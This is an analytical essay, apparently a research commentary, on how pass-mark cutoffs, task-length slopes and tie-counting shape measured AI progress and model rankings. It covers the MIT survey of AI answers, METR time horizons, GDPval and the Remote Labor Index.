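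Tracking down a bug for a day may involve forty steps that each depend on the one before. A plan for a leadership programme may also take a day and have forty parts, but a weak section on coaching doesn't ruin the section on the budget. METR's choice of tasks fits this account. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

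Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, though. Computing and mathematical jobs are the occupations closest to METR's tasks, but their slope in the March version was −0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.18, which is far from METR's slope. The steepest decline was in personal care and service, at −0.93. Only about a quarter of the job families had a decline statistically distinguishable from zero. The fitted slope for construction was slightly positive, so a time horizon for it would be meaningless.

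METR's research note, which came out shortly before the MIT results, describes two things that flatten the slope in METR's own data. One is noise in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its experts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

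The other is occasional failure on very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. To measure the effect, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

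The survey shows much more failure on easy tasks than METR's tests do. With a cutoff of 7, the fitted line predicts that evaluators accept only 70% of answers to five-minute tasks. Some of the other 30% are wrong, like the restaurant bills that charged twice for the calamari. But evaluators can also reject a short answer because of its tone or layout, which METR's scoring programs can't do.

Evaluators' mistakes also flatten the curve. If an evaluator passes 90% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, and the share of good answers falls from 95% on short tasks to 5% on long ones, the acceptance rate falls only from 87% to 28%. In log-odds, that is about half of the true decline. Mertens and colleagues write that such noise is unlikely to bias their estimates materially, which seems too optimistic for a logistic slope. Still, these error rates would flatten a slope of −1.08 only to about −0.5,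 not to −0.27. The difference between the slopes is probably partly real and partly due to how the survey measures success, and the 700-word limit on answers may account for some of it.

### How fast is AI improving?

To estimate progress, Mertens and colleagues add the release date to the line:

$$\text{log-odds} = a + dR + b\log_{10}T$$

*R* is a model's release date in years, and *d* is the yearly rise in the log-odds of acceptance. The fit uses only frontier models, meaning the leading models of each quarter. With a cutoff of 7, *b* is −0.308 and *d* is 0.411, so the odds of acceptance multiply by about 1.5 each year.

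There are two ways to turn this into a speed. One is to ask how long it takes for the time horizon to double. Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by log₁₀(2) × |*b*|, which is about 0.093, and a year of progress raises them by 0.411. So progress makes up for a doubling in 0.093 / 0.411 years, or 2.7 months:

$$\text{horizon doubling time} = \frac{\log_{10}(2)\times|b|}{d}$$

The alternative is to ask how long it takes for the failure rate at a fixed task length to halve. If *p* is the success rate, a steady rise in the log-odds increases *p* by about *d* × *p* × (1 − *p*) per year. The failure rate is 1 − *p*, so it shrinks by a fraction of about *d* × *p* per year, and

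$$\text{failure-rate halving time} \approx \frac{\ln(2)}{d\,p}$$

For a five-minute task, the line predicts a failure rate of about 26% for models released in December 2024 and about 19% a year later. At that pace, the failure rate halves in 2.2 years. For a 24-hour task, where the success rate *p* is lower, halving takes up to 2.8 years. The figures "every 2.7 months" and "every two to three years" describe the same movement of the same curve.

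The July results for all three cutoffs are:

| Cutoff | Horizon doubling time | Failure-rate halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| 9 | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

AI is improving fastest at superior work when progress is measured by doubling time, but slowest when it is measured by halving time. Mertens and colleagues describe progress at the higher cutoffs as even faster, which is true only of the doubling times.

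The gain in log-odds is much the same at every cutoff. Across all 41 models, those released in 2025 or later do better than earlier ones on a task of median length by about 0.37 at cutoffs of 7 and 8, and 0.44 at a cutoff of 9. The doubling time and the halving time disagree mainly because the doubling time depends on the slope of the curve, which is flatter at a cutoff of 9, while the halving time depends on the acceptance rate, which is lower there. Even if *d* were identical, replacing the slope of −0.27 with −0.21 would shorten the doubling time by 22%, while replacing an acceptance rate of 60% with 27% would more than double the halving time.

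Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. They point out that a very slight rise in a nearly flat curve makes the horizon grow enormously fast, although hardly any more work becomes acceptable. That is a good reason not to put much weight on the 1.6 months. But the halving time makes progress from a low base look slow. A model that goes from 10% to 20% acceptance produces twice as much usable work, while its failure rate only falls from 90% to 80%. The simplest way to compare cutoffs is to use *d* itself.

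The same caution applies to comparisons with METR. In the announcement of its January task suite, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months since GPT-2. For models since 2024, it is 89 days with the new tasks and 109 days with the old ones, so the choice of tasks changes the estimate here as well. Faisal reports roughly 3.6 months from the November update. Apart from the 7-month figure, these numbers look close to the survey's 2.7 months.

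With a slope of −1.08, however, doubling the horizon every 3.6 months requires the log-odds to rise by about 1.1 a year, more than two and a half times as fast as in the survey. At that pace, the success rate on a task of fixed length would go from 10% to 90% in about four years, compared with almost eleven at the survey's pace. The comparison is rough because the slope comes from METR's older data, but it suggests that AI was improving considerably faster on METR's tasks than on the survey's, even though the survey has the shorter doubling time.

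### Projections for 2030

Mertens and colleagues also project that, if the fitted trend continues, the acceptance rate in 2030 will be 88–97% with a cutoff of 7, 85–96% with a cutoff of 8 and 78–91% with a cutoff of 9. The ranges reflect the different starting points of shorter and longer tasks.

The cutoffs seem to matter much less by then, but this is partly because all the curves flatten as they approach 100%. The gap in failure rates is still wide, as the projections imply that 3–12% of answers fail with a cutoff of 7 and 9–22% with a cutoff of 9.

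For a four-hour task and a cutoff of 7, the line implies that the acceptance rate for frontier models will rise from 63% at the start of 2025 to 93% at the start of 2030, when one answer in 14 would still not be usable without edits. The predicted rate doesn't reach 99% until late 2034, so the paper predicts that near-perfect work will take years longer than good work.

All of this assumes that *d* and the slope stay constant and that the logistic curve is the right shape. The data aren't enough to confirm the shape, because most observed acceptance rates are between 40% and 70% and the projections are above that. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with a different S-shaped curve, but they note that other shapes could give quite different dates for very high success rates.

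They call their projections an upper bound because spending on computing power may hit limits and improvements in algorithms and hardware may slow. Evidence since then doesn't point to a slowdown, as METR's November 2026 update still found exponential growth. METR measures software and research tasks, not office work in general, but its finding makes "upper bound" a risky label.

The March version had a doubling time of 3.8 months and projected acceptance rates of 80–95% by 2029. The July projections are higher, but they are for a year later. One more year at the July pace would raise 80–95% to about 86–97%, so the forecast has barely changed.

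Part of the drop in the doubling time from 3.8 to 2.7 months comes from a flatter slope between task length and acceptance. For the third quarter of 2025, the March version predicted acceptance rates of 79% on five-minute tasks and 60% on 24-hour tasks, which implies a slope of about −0.37 for frontier models. In July, the slope was −0.31. That change alone would have cut the doubling time to about 3.1 months, even if the answers had improved no faster.

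Ratings of 8 and 9 compare an answer with the work of an average worker, who may well be using AI for the same task by 2030. If participants raise their idea of average work to match, fewer answers of the same quality will count as superior, which further complicates the projections for the higher cutoffs. The cutoff of 7 seems less affected, though managers may also come to expect more from work they call sufficient.

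### When a pass mark makes progress look sudden

The title of the MIT paper contrasts two ways automation could progress. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it gradually gets better at everything. Mertens and colleagues see their flat curve as evidence for a rising tide and METR's steep one as evidence for a crashing wave.

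The slope describes how much acceptance differs between short and long tasks at one moment, so it doesn't by itself determine how suddenly things change for a particular worker. For someone whose task always takes four hours, that depends on *d*, the yearly rise in the log-odds of acceptance. The survey supports the rising tide because its *d* is modest. If *d* were large, acceptance would rise very fast even with a flat curve.

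The pass mark can also affect whether progress looks sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models got larger. Suppose an arithmetic answer has five digits. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. If it improves steadily to 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 59% of the time. On a test that counts only perfect answers, its score stays near zero for a long while and then rises steeply.

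"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the arithmetic of models from the GPT-3 family by how many digits were wrong instead of by whether the whole answer was correct. The sudden jumps in performance as models got larger then mostly became smooth improvement. The paper also deliberately produced a jump in simple neural networks that reconstruct images, whose errors shrink gradually as the networks grow. When a reconstruction counted as a success only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

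A cutoff on a rating scale works in a similar way, but how abrupt the change looks depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose the cutoff is 7 and the average quality of a model's answers rises from 6 to 8. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of answers that pass rises from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises only from 31% to 69%. In the March version of the survey, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.95.

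That figure includes differences between tasks, between models and in how strict participants were. A single firm has fewer kinds of tasks and perhaps one manager who decides, so it could experience a much more sudden change than the survey's average suggests, even if that average is right. METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest this, since the model either always succeeded or always failed on many individual tasks of similar length.

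Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues have replied that a strict pass mark is often the right one. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei (2023) argued that someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 isn't much help. A restaurant bill that is off by $3 isn't much help either. If the restaurant can use only correct bills, a sudden rise in correct bills is a sudden change for the restaurant, even if the model's arithmetic improved smoothly.

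Some jumps remain even when the scoring is gradual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during training. On several tests, including school maths problems, performance stayed near chance until the models reached a certain level on this measure, then started to climb. This happened with continuous scores too.

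The MIT ratings could help tell these cases apart for office work. For tasks of similar length in a single occupation, one could plot the average rating and the share of answers that pass at cutoffs of 7, 8 and 9 against the models' release dates. A jump in one of the shares would come from the cutoff if the average rose steadily, but if the average jumped too, the models would have improved quickly whatever the cutoff.

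## When the cutoff changes which model looks better

Raising the cutoff lowers every model's acceptance rate, but by different amounts, so a model can lead when an answer only has to be usable and fall behind when it has to be excellent.

### Steady and uneven models

Suppose the quality of model A's answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, on an arbitrary scale. Model B's answers have a lower mean, 0.3, but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.6. With a cutoff of 0, evaluators accept 69% of A's answers and 57% of B's. With a cutoff of 2, they accept 7% of A's and 14% of B's. So B produces both more failures and more excellent answers than A.

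A restaurant that hands its bills straight to customers should prefer model A, while an advertising agency that asks for fifty slogans and keeps the best one should prefer model B.

A leads at every cutoff *c* only if

$$P(A \ge c) \ge P(B \ge c) \quad \text{for every } c$$

Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. On a chart of acceptance rate against cutoff, A's curve never falls below B's. When the condition holds, we can compare the models without deciding how much better a 9 is than an 8. A's average is at least as high as B's whatever value we give each rating, as long as higher ratings never count for less.

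Two bell curves with different spreads always cross somewhere. If μ is a model's mean and σ its standard deviation, the crossing is at

$$c^* = \frac{\mu_A\sigma_B - \mu_B\sigma_A}{\sigma_B - \sigma_A}$$

In the example, the curves cross at a cutoff of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, where both models have an acceptance rate of 37%. Often the crossing doesn't matter in practice, though. If B's standard deviation were 1.05, the curves would cross at 4.5, and almost none of either model's answers would be that good.

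### Lessons from school tests

Education researchers met this problem long before anyone rated language models. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, each US state chose a pass mark for "proficient", and schools with too few proficient students faced sanctions. States often published the share of students in each category without the average scores, so people compared groups of students by their pass rates. *The problem with "proficiency"* (Ho, 2008) and *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs* (Holland, 2002) showed that these comparisons can mislead, because the gap between two groups' pass rates depends on the pass mark.

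This happens even if the curves never cross. Suppose models C and D have mean scores of 0.5 and 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a cutoff halfway between the means, C leads by 20 percentage points (60% against 40%). With a cutoff of 2, it leads by only 4 points (6.7% against 2.3%), and with a cutoff of −2 by less than 2 (99.4% against 97.7%). C is better by the same amount in each case, but the gap in pass rates is larger when the cutoff is near the middle of the distributions, because more answers are close to it.

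Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose the cutoff stays at 1.5 and both models improve at the same pace. C starts 9 points ahead (16% against 7%). After both means have risen by 1, it is 19 points ahead (50% against 31%), and after they have risen by another 1.5, it is 9 points ahead again (93% against 84%). Someone following only the pass rates would conclude that D fell behind and then caught up. Holland showed that the gap in pass rates and the gap in percentiles can move in opposite directions in this way. Cheap AI models will therefore seem to catch up with expensive ones whenever a test gets easy enough for both, even if the difference in quality has not shrunk.

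*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests how well models use software tools. A model passes a task if its answer covers a high enough share of the required facts. Raising that share from 50% to 75% lowers the pass rate of Muse Spark, a leading model, from 89.6% to 82.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 55.8% to 40.2%, about twice as many percentage points. In log-odds, the two drops are nearly equal, at 0.62 for Muse Spark and 0.63 for Haiku. Muse Spark loses fewer percentage points because its rate is closer to 100%, so Haiku's larger drop doesn't show that the weaker model relies more on half-finished answers.

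Pass rates can also rise when the average doesn't. Eduwonkette (2008) pointed out in *Scale Score Magic!* that New York's average English score was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, while the share of proficient students rose from 68% to 71%. This can happen if students just below the pass mark gain a little and others lose a little. An update to a language model could have the same effect by turning some 6s into 7s and some 9s into 8s.

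The standard statistical correction converts each pass rate into the number of standard deviations between the cutoff and the mean. For C and D, this gives a difference of 0.5 at every cutoff, but for A and B, it puts A ahead by 0.31 at a cutoff of 0 and B ahead by 0.44 at a cutoff of 2. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, explain that the correction works only if both groups have the same spread, or if some rescaling of the scores would give them the same spread. In US national test data from 2009, they found that changes in the corrected gap still depended substantially on the pass mark. Log-odds have the same limitation, because they correct for gaps shrinking near 0% and 100% but can't remove a real change in which model is ahead.

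### Large older models against small newer ones

The MIT survey has enough data to check whether changing the cutoff changes which group of models looks better. Mertens and colleagues modeled the acceptance rate at each cutoff using task length, whether a model is large, and whether it came out in 2025 or later. They let the effects of size and newness vary with task length. The published coefficients are enough to calculate predicted rates for large older models, such as GPT-4o, and small newer ones, such as GPT-5-mini.

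With a cutoff of 7 and a task of median length (165 minutes, whose base-10 logarithm is 2.217), the log-odds for large older models are

$$0.636 - 0.242(2.217) + 0.480 - 0.097(2.217) \approx 0.364$$

which corresponds to an acceptance rate of 59.0%. The other rates in this table come from the same calculation, and the paper doesn't report them:

| Task length | Cutoff | Large older models | Small newer models |
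|---|---|---|---|
| 165 minutes | 7 | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| 165 minutes | 8 | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| 165 minutes | 9 | 23.6% | 28.2% |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 68.5% | 66.1% |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| 10 minutes | 9 | 30.1% | 32.5% |

On the median task, the small newer models and the large older models are nearly tied at a cutoff of 7, but the small newer models are clearly ahead at 9. On ten-minute tasks, the large older models are ahead at cutoffs of 7 and 8 but behind at 9.

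The large older models lead only on shorter tasks, and the range of tasks on which they lead shrinks as the cutoff rises. With a cutoff of 7, they lead on tasks shorter than about 73 minutes. With a cutoff of 8, the limit is about 27 minutes, and with a cutoff of 9 it is one minute, which is shorter than almost every task in the survey. A firm that only needs usable answers to short questions might therefore choose an older large model, while a firm that wants excellent answers would choose a newer small model for nearly everything.

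Mertens and colleagues publish a standard error for each coefficient but not how the errors are correlated, so the margin of error for these gaps can only be estimated roughly. There are 6 large older models and 11 small newer ones, so if the ratings were spread evenly over all 41 models, the groups would have about 8,900 and 16,300 ratings. If those ratings are treated as independent, the margin of error for each gap on the median task is a little over one point. The gap of 1.1 points at a cutoff of 7 could then easily be chance, while the gap of 4.6 points at a cutoff of 9 couldn't. The reversal on ten-minute tasks is less certain, because both gaps are only 2.4 points and the median task is far from ten minutes.

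The group definitions are probably a bigger source of doubt. The fit assumes that newness adds as much to the log-odds for small models as for large ones. If newness helped small models less, the predictions for small newer models would be too high. The groups also contain very different models. The small newer models include both GPT-5-mini and Gemma 3 1B, which has only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). A firm therefore can't choose a model from its group's average.

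"Large" means more than 100 billion parameters in total, including those a model doesn't use for every word. Llama 4 Scout counts as large because it has 109 billion, though it uses only 17 billion at a time, while Llama 3.1 70B counts as small. Many companies don't publish the size of their models, so the researchers had to classify those models by other means. They classified o4-mini as large and GPT-5-mini as small. In practice, the comparison is partly between companies' flagship models of 2023–24 and their cheaper models of 2025.

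Newer models might do better at the top of the scale because they write more polished answers, which could turn 8s into 9s without making wrong answers acceptable. The survey can't test this because each answer gets only one overall rating.

### How often rankings change elsewhere

Other recent evaluations have compared individual systems at several pass marks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, gave AI agents 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as comparing products and planning trips. GPT-5.4 graded each part of the result from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed with people's about as well as people's grades agreed with each other. A task passes if the weighted score is at least 85% and no part gets less than 3. The researchers then recalculated the pass rates with other marks. These five systems all ran in OpenAI's Codex agent:

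| Model | 75% mark | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48% | 38% | 30% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 43% | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium effort | 71% | 56% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, high effort | 62% | 58% | 39% | 19% | 6% |

GPT-6 Luna is well ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra at the 75% cutoff, level with it at 85% and behind at 95%. It is level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 75% but passes only half as many tasks at 90%. The best effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can also depend on the cutoff. GPT-6 Sol does better with medium effort at 75% and with high effort at 85%.

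Some of these crossings are probably luck. At the 95% mark, GPT-6 Luna passes only 4 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra 7, and a search through 19 systems will find some pairs that change places. The overall ranking is fairly stable: its correlation with the ranking at the 85% mark is at least 0.94 for marks from 75% to 90% (1 would mean an identical order) and falls to 0.87 at 95%. Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 is first at every mark, so the choice of mark hardly matters for finding the strongest system here, though it can matter for choosing between two cheaper ones.

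A model's rank changes most when unusually many or few of its results are close to the pass mark. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared ten models by how often they made up references. When probable matches with real publications were also counted as real, eight models moved by at most one place. The two that moved further were Kimi K2.5, which had unusually many probable matches, and Mistral Small 3, which had few. In *JevBench* (2026), a test of whether models' probabilities are consistent with each other, none of the 21 models moved more than 4 places when the permitted error was between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.2, one model rose 15 places because two thirds of its errors were between 0.05 and 0.2.

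Moving the cutoff has little effect if few results are near it. *Stargazer* (2026) tests models on fitting astronomical data, and most attempts either recover the right answer almost exactly or miss it badly. Only 17% score between 0.7 and 0.9, so moving the 0.8 cutoff by 0.1 in either direction changes overall pass rates by less than five percentage points and mostly preserves the models' order. Even large changes in pass rates may not affect the order. In *TraceDance* (2026), a more lenient cutoff raised the success rate for one group of agent behaviours from 8.1% to 26.8%, but the groups stayed in the same order.

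By this reasoning, raising the cutoff from 7 to 8 should change model rankings in the MIT survey less than raising it from 8 to 9, since about 10% of answers change from pass to fail in the first case and 23% in the second. The table of large and small models fits this, since the gap between them on the median task grows by about one point from 7 to 8 and by two and a half from 8 to 9.

Rankings also change for reasons unrelated to quality. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions and reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs. When two models are nearly tied, a change of order at a new cutoff is weak evidence that their curves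 cross.

### What researchers could report instead

The simplest remedy is to publish the share of answers at each rating. Holland recommended fuller displays of this kind for school tests, and Education Week's *Student Achievement* (2002) described his charts, which show the percentage of students below every possible score. A crossing is then visible at once. For the median task in the MIT survey, the calculation above implies this split:

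| Rating | Large older models | Small newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or lower | 41% | 40% |
| 7 | 11% | 10% |
| 8 | 24% | 22% |
| 9 | 24% | 28% |

A full version would also separate the ratings from 1 to 6, which matters to a firm willing to make minor edits. But it would have nine shares for each of 41 models, or 369 numbers. Many of these would be based on few ratings, and they wouldn't produce a ranking.

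Reporting several cutoffs is a compromise. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where a solution can always be improved. When a model had to match the median human contestant, the top ten models were statistically tied. When it had to match the contest winner, the newer models separated into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. Using six cutoffs per contest separated the newer models into three groups and still gave every earlier model some credit.

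Researchers can also test for stochastic dominance directly. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) did this for how well models follow instructions and how often they produce toxic text. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to models scored on several measures at once. Because real curves often cross slightly, both papers use tests that tolerate some crossing, which requires choosing another cutoff for how much to allow.

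An ordered-response model gives a single number for each comparison. It treats a rating as a sign of an underlying quality that nobody observes directly, so that an answer gets a 7 if its quality is between two boundaries and an 8 if it is just above the upper one. The usual version has a separate starting level *a* for each cutoff *c* but the same effect *β* at all of them:

$$\text{log-odds of a rating of at least } c = a_c + \beta x$$

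If *x* is 1 for newer models and *β* is 0.3, being newer adds 0.3 to the log-odds of getting at least a 7, of getting at least an 8, and of getting a 9. The proportional-odds assumption is that the effect is the same at every cutoff. It lets researchers use every rating instead of only passes and failures, which usually gives smaller margins of error. But it also rules out crossings before any data are analyzed, because a model that leads at one cutoff must lead at all of them.

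The MIT data don't fit the proportional-odds assumption well. On the median task, the published coefficients imply that being large adds 0.26 to the log-odds at a cutoff of 7, 0.23 at 8 and 0.16 at 9, while being newer adds 0.31, 0.32 and 0.40. A proportional-odds model would average these effects across cutoffs and probably show small newer models slightly ahead of large older ones at every level, when they are nearly tied at 7 and the small newer models clearly lead at 9. Researchers can check the assumption by fitting each cutoff separately, as Mertens and colleagues did, and comparing the effects. If the effects differ, researchers can report them separately or use a model that allows different spreads, though this means more numbers and wider margins of error.

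Mean ratings are even simpler, but they treat every step on the scale as equally large. Suppose one model always gets a 7, while another gets a 4 half the time and a 9 the other half. The steady model wins by 7 to 6.5. If a superior answer, rated 9, should count as 11, the uneven model wins by 7.5 to 7. The wording of the MIT scale gives no basis for choosing between these values. A few very low scores can also have a large effect on a mean. In EverydayBench, an answer in the wrong file format scores zero, which lowers the mean much more than a near miss does, although both count as failures in the pass rate. One system ranked eighth by pass rate but seventeenth by mean score.

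Head-to-head comparison needs no scale, only a judgment of which of two answers is better. Ho and Reardon recommend a related statistic for school tests, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another, and show how to estimate it from a few categories. For models A and B at the start of this section, A's answer is better 54% of the time, but that figure doesn't show that B produces twice as many excellent answers. For the MIT groups on the median task, if all ratings of 6 or lower count as equal, the split above means that the small newer models get the higher rating 37% of the time, get the lower one 34% of the time, and tie 29% of the time. The result therefore depends on how one treats ties, as it does in GDPval.

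Head-to-head results may not produce a ranking either. Suppose model X gets ratings of 2, 4 and 9 equally often, Y gets 1, 6 and 8, and Z gets 3, 5 and 7. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each in five of nine possible pairings. All three have a mean of 5 and the same acceptance rate at a cutoff of 7, but only X gets any 9s.

The MIT survey could provide such comparisons without new ratings, because each participant rated five answers to the same problem. That makes ten pairs per problem and about 120,000 in total. In a new study, reading two long answers side by side would take a lot of effort. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests having both models answer, showing the person only one of the answers, chosen at random, and asking them to rate it. The statistical analysis also uses features of the unseen answer. This saves reading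 time, but the result again depends on a rating scale.

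## Judging AI work against a professional's finished work

Participants in the MIT survey had to compare an answer with an average worker's to give it an 8 or a 9, but they never saw the average worker's answer. A hotel manager who mostly trains beginners may picture a worse roster from the average worker than a manager with an experienced team does.

A reference deliverable is a professional's finished work on the same task, and it gives every evaluator the same thing to compare with. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best AI system they tested matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compared AI work with freelancers' projects and found that the best system they tested matched or beat the freelancer 2.5% of the time. Both results date from autumn 2025.

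### How GDPval works

GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants got to contribute. Each wrote a request based on work they had done, attached any files it needed and supplied the finished product. At least three people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks.

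In one task described by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and screenshots into a branded PDF about handling reservations. Another task is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every amplifier, microphone and monitor goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes a professional about seven hours and produces work that can be handed to a colleague or a concert venue, rather than a 700-word answer.

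The published comparisons use 220 of the tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation saw the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, which they then ranked. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, at 47.6%. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half the tasks", which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to just under half. Claude was strongest on layout and visual polish, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. A single preference combines all of these qualities, so a well-designed report can beat a more complete one.

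### What to do with ties

The cutoff is "as good as the professional's work" if ties count as successes, and "better than the professional's work" if only wins count. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both rates. By default, Epoch AI's own chart shows only wins, while OpenAI's announcements of new models give wins plus ties. The same model can therefore have two correct but quite different GDPval scores.

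Suppose experts prefer a model's work on 40 tasks out of 100, prefer the professional's on 40 and call the other 20 a tie. The model scores 40% if only wins count and 60% if ties count too. It is exactly as good as the professional, but only the method of counting each tie as half a win gives it 50%. In general, if *t* is the share of ties, a model that equals the professional scores

$$\text{wins} = 50\% - \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{wins plus ties} = 50\% + \frac{t}{2}$$

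In their 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues count wins plus ties and treat a score of 50% as parity with experts. That threshold is too low if there are any ties, because a model that scores exactly 50% then loses more often than it wins.

The labels on these scores aren't always reliable either. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often experts rate the model's work better than the professional's, and report 39.0% for GPT-5. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports 38.8% for GPT-5 as the rate of wins *or ties*. One of these labels is probably wrong, unless experts hardly ever chose a tie.

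Neither way of counting measures how much of the work was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. These experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and thought 23% were better than the professional's work. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable and usable, but weaker than the professional's.

So roughly 71% of the losing deliverables were usable. If the sample is typical, and if everything that won or tied was usable too, the share of usable work is

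$$38.8\% + 0.71 \times 61.2\% \approx 82\%$$

GPT-5's work therefore scores 39% with one cutoff and about 82% with another. The 82% is my own calculation and counts every winner as usable, but nobody rechecked the winners, and some would presumably have been bad. "Could be used" is also a looser standard than the MIT survey's "no edits". Still, about half of GPT-5's losses were losses only because an experienced professional did the job better.

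### The latest GDPval scores

Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9%, counting wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scored 82.3%, slightly below ordinary GPT-5.5, so differences of two or three points probably don't mean much.

The table combines wins and ties into one score. A score of 84.9% could be about 80% wins and 5% ties, or about 45% wins and 40% ties. In the first case, the judges would usually prefer the model's work, and in the second they would often see no difference. The table also doesn't identify the judges, who could be human experts or OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval.

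For the newest models, the available scores come from AI judges. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the 220 tasks as GDPval-AA and describes the procedure in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A judge sees two models' deliverables for the same task and picks the better one. The judge varies between comparisons and is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts the odds of winning, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

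In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so there is no clear leader. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating is fixed at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, judges should prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

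The Elo of 1866 is a different kind of result from GPT-5.5's 84.9%, because it comes from comparing the model's work with another model's. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set human experts' work at about 1000, but the current scale has a different anchor. A manager therefore can't tell from the score how often the model's work would match a professional's.

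### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, most of them from Upwork freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and photorealistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Other projects included floor plans, browser games, sound effects and interactive charts. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

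Evaluators read the brief, look at the freelancer's deliverable and give the AI's deliverable one of three ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Falls short of the freelancer's work, so that a reasonable client would not accept it |
| 2 | Meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | Meets the standard for 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work |

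The automation rate is the percentage of projects that a majority of three evaluators scored 2 or 3. Counting only 3s would be equivalent to counting only wins in GDPval.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work lets evaluators reject such designs. It also discourages them from rejecting a logo just because they dislike blue.

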